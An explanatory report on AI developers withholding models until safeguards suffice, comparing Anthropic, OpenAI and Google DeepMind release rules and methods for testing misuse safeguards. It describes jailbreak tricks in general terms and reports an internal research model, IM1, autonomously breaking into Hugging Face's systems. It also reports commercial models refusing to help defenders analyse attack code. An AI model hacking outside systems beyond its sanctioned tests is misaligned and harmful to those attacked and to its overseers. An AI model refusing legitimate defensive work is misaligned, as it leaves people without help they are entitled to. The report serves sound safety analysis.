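# AI models withheld until safeguards are adequate: release conditions, how they were met or dropped, and what the delay achieved

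## What it means to withhold a model until it is safe enough

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public. Two months later it released a model of the same class with safeguards. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and general release had to wait for safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse or misbehaviour of a released model less likely or less harmful.

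Conditional non-release is a useful name for a developer's decision to withhold a working capability from general use until a stated or implied condition is met. Such decisions go back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2.

Many models reach the public late for other reasons. A commercial delay lasts until the developer has the money or hardware it needs. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded model of June 2026, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once there was enough computing capacity. That timing did not depend on safety. An ordinary test period is harder to distinguish from conditional non-release, because in both cases a few users get the model early while the developer looks for faults. But a test period ends in release unless a problem is found, whereas under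 conditional non-release the model is withheld unless someone shows that the condition has been met.

A permanent refusal to release a model has no release condition. Anthropic's announcement also included such a refusal, since the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It hoped to release "Mythos-class" capability in a later model, so it makes more sense to speak of withholding a capability than of withholding a particular model.

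### What the developer has to settle

A developer withholds a model because it fears a particular harm from general use, which for Mythos Preview was cyberattack. The release condition is what has to change before the developer makes the model generally available. It can concern the model (its safeguards work) or the world around it (software makers have had time to fix flaws in their products). Developers tend to treat these as one condition, although either could be met without the other. The developer judges whether the condition has been met unless it names an outsider to do so.

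The developer must also decide who may use the model in the meantime. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Finally, the developer may set itself a deadline or commit to reporting publicly. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities its partners had fixed. It set no date for general release and did not promise a similar report on the progress of the safeguards.

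An outsider can check a release condition only if it answers five questions:

1. Which harm must the safeguards prevent?
2. What measure shows whether they prevent it?
3. What level on that measure is enough?
4. Who judges whether the safeguards have reached that level?
5. By when?

Suppose a developer promised to release a model to the public once a named outside laboratory had spent 500 hours attacking its safeguards and had got the model to complete fewer than one in a hundred of a fixed set of computer break-ins, with the result to be published by 1 October. People could dispute the 500 hours or the one in a hundred, but in October anyone could tell whether the developer had kept its promise. A promise of safeguards that "block the most dangerous outputs" roughly identifies the harm to prevent, but lets the developer choose the tester, the test, the passing score and the deadline.

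Developers can gain from withholding a model as well as from releasing it, and a checkable release condition means outsiders do not have to guess at the motive. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) judged Anthropic's caution warranted, but he also remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical treatment of release decisions, adds another motive, which is that controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and customers' dependence on the developer, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

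The date is the easiest of the five to leave out. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues observe in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind govern whether to deploy a model but not when. A condition without a date can never fail, because the developer can always answer that the work continues. An event can serve instead of a calendar date. Commey lists events that should reopen a decision, including the appearance of comparable downloadable models abroad, a steep fall in the cost of running them, and a failure to put promised protections in place.

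Developers also have a respectable reason not to specify how strong safeguards must be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, no score proves a safeguard adequate. A release condition can at most specify how hard competent people must try to break the safeguard, and fail, before the developer releases the model, but this is still a level that an outsider can check.

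### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

Developers build some safeguards into the model through refusal training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. Other safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's computers. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cyberattacks, a less capable model answers instead. Developers can also check who their users are, watch how they use the model, and close accounts.

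A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives examples that need no technical skill. A user might write a request in Morse code or in Swahili, which is scarce in training data. Or the user might split a task into innocent-looking pieces, asking in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires to join. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a class of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request.

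When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Developers therefore have to decide how far short of unbreakable safeguards can fall and still count as adequate.

Developers also have to decide how many harmless requests they are willing to block. Because these capabilities are dual use, an engineer testing her own company's defences types much the same things as an attacker would, and a classifier that relies only on the text will sometimes block her. This is the reason for trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted users a version with fewer safeguards.

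How much protection a model needs depends on its uplift, meaning how much more harm a person can do with it than with other available tools. A model that repeats what any search engine would find gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Uplift shrinks when a rival releases something similar, so a developer can come to regard a release as acceptable without having improved its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a long run of such releases can add a great deal of risk, even if each adds only a little to what already exists.

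### The ladder of access

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from models that only the developer can use to models published with their training data. Safety decisions depend on how much the developer can still do after giving others access, and five levels are enough to describe that.

| Rung | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
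|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and systems | Change it or shut it down | Google's Flamingo |
| Vetted partners | Approved organisations | Monitor use, cut a partner off | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Block requests, tighten filters, withdraw the model | Claude Fable 5 |
| Public service without safeguards | Anyone with an account | Monitor use and withdraw the model | Claude Opus 4.6, as regards cyberattack |
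| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing about copies already made | DeepSeek's R1 |

The same model can be released under several levels of restriction at once. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for the vetted users of Mythos 5. The level of restriction can also differ by hazard. Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, had no safeguards that blocked cyber misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic was planning a version of Fable 5 for selected biologists with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

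The access levels are also less secure than they look in a table. Solaiman points out that approved users can share passwords or screens with unapproved people, or pass on the model itself if they hold a copy. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the model later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer, so anyone who has the weights has the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, run and alter. Publishing the weights is the one release step that a developer cannot take back. As long as a model runs on the developer's computers, every request passes through them, and the developer can update a filter or switch the model off. In 2026, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5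 and later restored it.

Once people have downloaded the weights, Zhang notes, they can copy, modify and redistribute the model without the developer seeing it. The external safeguards are lost immediately, because nobody running a model at home needs to install the developer's classifier. Refusal training remains in the weights, but a user can undo it with further training on harmful examples. Websites that host models can take a dangerous one down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stops many casual users but not a determined one who has kept a copy.

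Not everyone who can download a model can run it. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it, Commey reports, and few criminals own that many. But that barrier can fall as computing gets cheaper, and the developer can't control when that happens.

### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by models

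Classifiers and identity checks guard against people with bad intentions. A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for, by pursuing a task in ways that both its developer and its user would reject. This tendency is usually called misalignment.

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's investigation, which Commey summarises, identified the main driver as IM1, a research model that OpenAI used only internally and was putting through cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. The harm reached an outside company even though IM1 was at the lowest level of release, with no public access.

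Vetting users does little against misbehaviour by the model itself, because a misaligned model is misaligned whoever uses it. Developers can instead reduce the risk by running the model in a sandbox, a sealed environment from which it cannot act on the outside world, or by requiring a person to approve consequential actions. They can also monitor the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, though this does not always reflect what the model is doing. To guard against misuse, a developer has to show that strangers can safely be given access before it releases the model. The risk of misbehaviour means it also has to show that the model is safe to run, and it must do so before giving the model to its own staff.

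### Two expectations about delay

Those who favour withholding expect it to give defenders time to prepare. Landolt and colleagues set out the reasoning for software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it, and then wait for users to install it. If both sides receive a new model on the same day, both work faster, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. If defenders receive it first, they can use the new model while attackers have only the previous generation. In the researchers' game-theoretic model, this gap is what protects people, so withholding the new model from everyone gives no protection, because defenders then have no better tools than attackers. This result assumes that attackers stay a generation behind until the developer releases the model.

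Critics doubt this, and expect withholding to let less careful suppliers take over. Anthropic shares part of the worry. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), it said it expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Legitimate users may also turn to other models. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused to handle the attackers' code, so they used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. This is a single incident, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused.

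Commey turns the disagreement into a calculation. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to the capability, such as stealing it, building it or downloading a rival's version. Suppose an actor finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that the actor still has none after t years is e^(−λt), which is how much an immediate release would have added to the actor's chance of having the capability by then. Commey's illustrative rates, which are not estimates, give sophisticated attackers an average wait of 1.05 years and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After one year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack the capability, so withholding would have held back a larger share of the defenders. But it would hold back almost all casual attackers, who have hardly any other route, so Commey does not conclude that release is better.

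Early access for selected defenders helps only if they finish their protective work before the public release and before attackers find a substitute for the model. On the same figures, a defender who needs six months on average to turn access into working protection has about a one-in-three chance of finishing in time with a three-month window, and nearly a two-in-three chance with a year. Waiting longer than a year adds very little, because attackers find a substitute first in roughly a third of cases.

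## What company safety rules say must be in place before release

Anthropic's promise about Mythos Preview concerned a single capability that the model already had. The largest developers also have standing rules for dangerous models they have not yet built. Each company names some capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and describes the safeguards it should have ready when a model crosses one. A company that followed a strict rule of this kind would automatically withhold a model that lacked those safeguards, even if its executives saw a commercial reason to release it.

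Anthropic published its first rules in September 2023, OpenAI in December of that year and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later in May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, 16 companies including these three signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Before the next summit, in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that it remained committed to them and pointed to its own framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the policies' shared features, although the companies word them differently.

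### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still included the pledge, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

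While the pledge was in force, Anthropic loosened the criteria for judging whether it had kept it. In version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, it replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also replaced lists of required safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve. On its page of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits to some lapses under the first version, including a round of tests finished three days late. That lapse could be identified only because the first version set a three-month testing interval, which the new version extended to six months.

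Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves against whom the company had to protect its model weights under a standard called ASL-3. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using a universal jailbreak to get past the safeguards, and much less from an employee stealing the weights. That may well be right. But a company that writes its own standard can revise it a week before having to meet it, and outsiders then have to judge its reasons for the change rather than whether it met the original standard.

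Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed the pledge itself. Anthropic (2026) presented this version as reinforcing what had worked and improving the rest. Three smaller revisions followed, then version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 8 July, which was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

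The difference is clearest at the lowest biological threshold, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Under the industry list, a developer with such a model should make "a strong argument" that neither its product nor the theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". That would probably require a strong case that the safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". Under the company list, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as good as ASL-3, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It expects to meet the industry standard too but does not guarantee it.

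The other three thresholds cover help with novel weapons, AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and AI that automates research. None of the four covers cyberattacks, and the changelog does not mention a cyber threshold being added or removed since February 2026. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview because of cyberattack risk, the best-known case of conditional non-release, therefore fell outside the policy's thresholds.

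Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a release goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must also approve the release if the case for it depends heavily on risks that rivals already pose. In some circumstances Anthropic must commission an outside review. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release.

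### What remains of the pledge

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Both require a "highly capable" model, Anthropic's term for one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The main test is whether AI doing the research has doubled the earlier rate of AI progress, or is about to. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, the threshold is two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain.

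In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or are close to having them, can make strong safety arguments. It must then match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does.

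On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this particular model had not met the threshold. An earlier outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

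Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have had to put the required safeguards in place at this point or stop. Under the new policy, Anthropic has neither duty to delay if even one close competitor lacks strong safety arguments. One duty applies only when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other only when all competitors have strong safety arguments.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, makes explicit that the company may hold back models even when the policy does not require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. The written policy did not plainly require it, and "keeping up" specifies neither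 a date nor a standard that outsiders could check.

### OpenAI's rule and its additions in 2026

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had the simplest release rule any of these companies has written. OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, and could deploy only a model that scored medium or below with its safeguards on. The rule was less strict than it sounds because OpenAI did the scoring itself, but a published score of "high" would have blocked a release.

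The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives meaningful help to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must not release a High model until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the next level, Critical, needs adequate safeguards during development.

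OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. Staff set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", in the words of OpenAI's announcement of the new version. The leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision and can review it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written at the time, says the suggested safeguards against misuse point in sensible directions but that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

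The Critical level came into use in 2026. After its research model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework and that a coming system, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the company's first. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run that teaches a model by rewarding its successes. OpenAI was still working on a framework to require this.

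OpenAI's statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with safeguards for each. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, because the July break-in showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain such models.

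The 35-second figure is unusually concrete for this field, and an auditor could in principle check it, but it measures how quickly OpenAI can stop a model it is already running. The statement mainly adds safeguards that apply earlier, before a model leaves the company, which is where the danger was in July. Neither the offline training nor the 35-second stop establishes how low the risk must be before the model is released to the public.

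### Google DeepMind's internal approval

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its safety rules: 1.0 from May 2024, 2.0 from February 2025, 3.0 from September 2025 and 3.1 from April 2026. The latest, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets thresholds called critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes extra measures.

An internal governance body at Google DeepMind must review and approve a safety case before the company can broadly deploy a model, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the model is safe enough for its intended use. If the safeguards are not ready, the body should withhold approval and the model should stay out of general use. The rule seems to leave room for narrower releases to selected partners.

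Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework raised the security standard for models open to misuse and added a section on governance. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the new version an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

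### The rules against the five questions

| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Catastrophe through chemical or biological weapons, AI sabotage or automated research | Severe harm through biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement | Severe harm at listed capability levels |
| What measure? | A "strong argument" | A Safeguards Report | A safety case |
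| What level is enough? | Catastrophic harm not "significantly more likely" | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Whatever the reviewing body accepts as adequate |
| Who judges? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on internal advice | Internal governance body |
| By when? | No date | No date | No date |

The companies are fairly specific about the harm and about who decides, but less specific in the third row. Suppose an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak for a newly released model after ten hours' work, and the developer blocks it the next day. At Anthropic, whether this broke the rule would depend on whether one day's success counts as getting round the safeguards "sustainably". OpenAI could reply that it watches its users and would have caught an attacker in time. Either answer might be reasonable, but an outsider could not show from the documents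 that it was wrong.

Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will be enough, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals on which it publicly grades itself. The roadmap comes closest to filling the last row of the table, but Anthropic calls these public goals and "not hard commitments".

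### When a rival releases first

All three companies allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

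Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because its addition to the risk would then be small. It would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. That policy required Anthropic to hold back unless a rival's behaviour excused it, but under the 2026 revision it has a duty to hold back only if its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful.

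Google DeepMind's version is looser. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. ConductAtlas finds a milder statement in the current text, that the company's security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

The argument for such clauses is that a company that withholds its model alone prevents little harm. In Commey's model, withholding protects people only while attackers cannot get the capability elsewhere, and they can once a rival releases it without safeguards. Meanwhile, the company that withholds turns away legitimate users. Anthropic adds that, in the longer term, if careful developers pause and others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research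 at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the related claim that a company can pull others towards better practices, and can pull harder if it leads.

The objection is that every company can use the same excuse. If two developers have equally dangerous models, the first might release early because it expects the second to, and the second might then point to the first. Each can truthfully say that it added little to the risk, though neither would have released if the other had held back. More companies could follow the same reasoning, and their small additions to the risk would accumulate, a concern raised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

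The wording of a clause affects how easily this can happen. OpenAI's applies only once a rival has developed or released something, and it requires OpenAI to stay stricter than that rival. Two companies that both obeyed such a clause could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other indefinitely, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. Both could still drop to just above the standards of the least careful company in the industry. Applying the clause also requires comparing the strength of two companies' safeguards, for which there is no agreed scale. Anthropic's duties depend on what it believes its competitors will "soon" develop, a forecast that outsiders cannot easily check. But if Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies on comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, it must publish its reasoning about those rivals.

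A company under commercial pressure will find it easier to show that a rival is close than that it is safe, so clauses of this kind are more likely to relax safeguards than to tighten them. Anthropic and OpenAI both now argue for common rules. On the day Anthropic's pause became public, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for shared safety standards under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI reasons that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check. Amodei wants legislation that includes limits on the pace of development.

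### Persuasion and the deep research model

A developer can also remove a harm from its rules while it is withholding a model. OpenAI did something like this in 2025, although the removal and the withholding are less closely connected than they first appear.

In early February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web for many minutes and writes a long report. It was available in ChatGPT but not through the API, which lets outside developers build a model into their own products. Persuasion was then one of the four risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The highest level in that category was for a model whose output was "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests.

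On 25 February OpenAI published its safety assessment of deep research. It rated the model medium for persuasion, and the framework allowed OpenAI to deploy models with that rating. In OpenAI's tests, the model wrote more persuasive arguments than the company's earlier releases, but not more persuasive ones than people did. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that it was deploying the model only in ChatGPT, and not in the API, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. It also thought the model was too slow and expensive to be well suited to mass disinformation.

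This reads like a release condition, and the technology news site TechCrunch reported it as one. OpenAI then told TechCrunch that the wording was mistaken and that its work on persuasion was separate from its plans for releasing the model, and it amended the document. If the correction is accurate, the API release was an ordinary product delay and never had a safety condition.

Seven weeks later, on 15 April, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in the second version of its framework. It said persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harms, and that it would deal with the problem through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to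 provide much of the response to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the danger.

OpenAI released deep research models in its API on 26 June 2025, ten weeks after the revision, apparently without citing any new safeguard against persuasion. In its guidance for developers, it warned instead that hostile text on a web page might trick the model into leaking private data. There is no public evidence that OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in order to release the model. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI's own correction is evidence against it.

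Even as first worded, OpenAI's condition would have given outsiders almost no assurance. A company that promises to wait while it reconsiders its approach can still decide anything afterward, including to stop measuring the risk.

Other companies and regulators did not follow OpenAI's lead. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI also includes harmful manipulation among the risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document written to comply with laws including the European Union's AI Act.

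## How developers and outside testers judge whether safeguards work

The companies' rules call for "strong" arguments and "sufficiently minimized" risk, but don't specify what evidence is enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to fill part of this gap in February 2025 with its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The document recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, then list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, and plan regular retests. The developer should then explain in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI wants third parties to collect or check the evidence and sees value in publishing the justification, with redactions if necessary.

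These steps organize the evidence but don't specify how much of it a developer needs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to an imaginary developer and arrives at a number. The example assumes that the model could do serious harm without safeguards, as does any developer that has withheld a model as too dangerous. Such a developer can no longer use another kind of safety case, described in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

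### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

The imaginary developer worries about novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. Its safeguards are refusal training, classifiers that check requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and daily fixes for known weaknesses.

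Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps along that route. The developer pays a red team, people who act as attackers, to try to get the model to answer the requests. The developer records how long each tester spends evading the safeguards and how many requests the tester gets answered. It also grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

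Account bans need a separate test because testers who keep losing their accounts have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. It sets the penalty by having another team try to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team could not use.

The next step turns these hours into risk. For any situation, the expected harm per year is

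R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage done by a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model at all. Experts estimate most of these quantities. The red team's results enter through a rule that stretches the time an attacker needs:

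p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Here Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with an unsafeguarded model, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get all r requests past the safeguards. If a novice would need 30 days with the unsafeguarded model and evading the safeguards takes another 60, they need 90 days to have the same chance of success, and many novices will have given up by then.

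Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40 novices attempt an attack each year, of whom 30 give up after 30 days and ten after 90. Without AI, their chances of success are 0.1% after 30 days and 1% after 90, which gives an average of 0.13 successful attacks a year. With an unsafeguarded model, the chances are 5% and 20%, which gives 3.5. If safeguards triple the time it takes to get any given amount of help, 90 days of work gives the same 5% chance as 30 days with the unsafeguarded model, and 30 days gives perhaps 1%. The total is then 0.8 successful attacks a year. The safeguards prevent more than three-quarters of the attacks that would succeed with the unsafeguarded model, but there are still 0.67 more a year than without AI.

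Whether 0.67 is acceptable depends on the limit, which Clymer and colleagues call T. The developer they describe releases the model only if its estimate is below T. None of the three companies sets such a number in its rules. A LessWrong post, *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, argues that fixing limits in advance leaves less room for motivated reasoning once the results are in.

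The calculation depends on six assumptions:

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
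6. They make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic figures. The third looks especially fragile, because a universal jailbreak posted online helps every novice at once. It also changes the shape of E(r), because after the initial effort of getting the jailbreak, an attacker can get further answers with almost no extra effort.

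For this reason the developer keeps testing after release. It commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within a month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to act on the model's help.

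That margin exists only for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make where a few requests can do significant damage, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. They also warn that one set of test requests can't easily represent a harm with many possible routes. Both difficulties apply to cyberattacks, the danger for which Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in 2026. The most detailed public method for showing that safeguards are adequate therefore suits slow biological projects much better than cyberattacks.

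### Rare attackers and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 malicious sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

This is the base-rate fallacy, in which a detector that sounds accurate produces mostly false alarms because the thing it looks for is rare. In an example from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), where 8 of every 100 requests are malicious, 44% of flags are correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors of AI agents that outsiders have taken over, a related problem. One detector that scored well on a standard measure gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacks. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would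 be correct. The share of correct alerts also depends on how closely the harmless sessions resemble attacks. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% when all of them were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

In the 10-million-session example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would stop one more attacker, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would avoid 95,000 false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a developer that wants people to check flagged sessions has to start from the number they can review. If its staff can review 2,000 sessions, the developer must set the classifier to flag about 0.02% of harmless traffic and accept the resulting catch rate.

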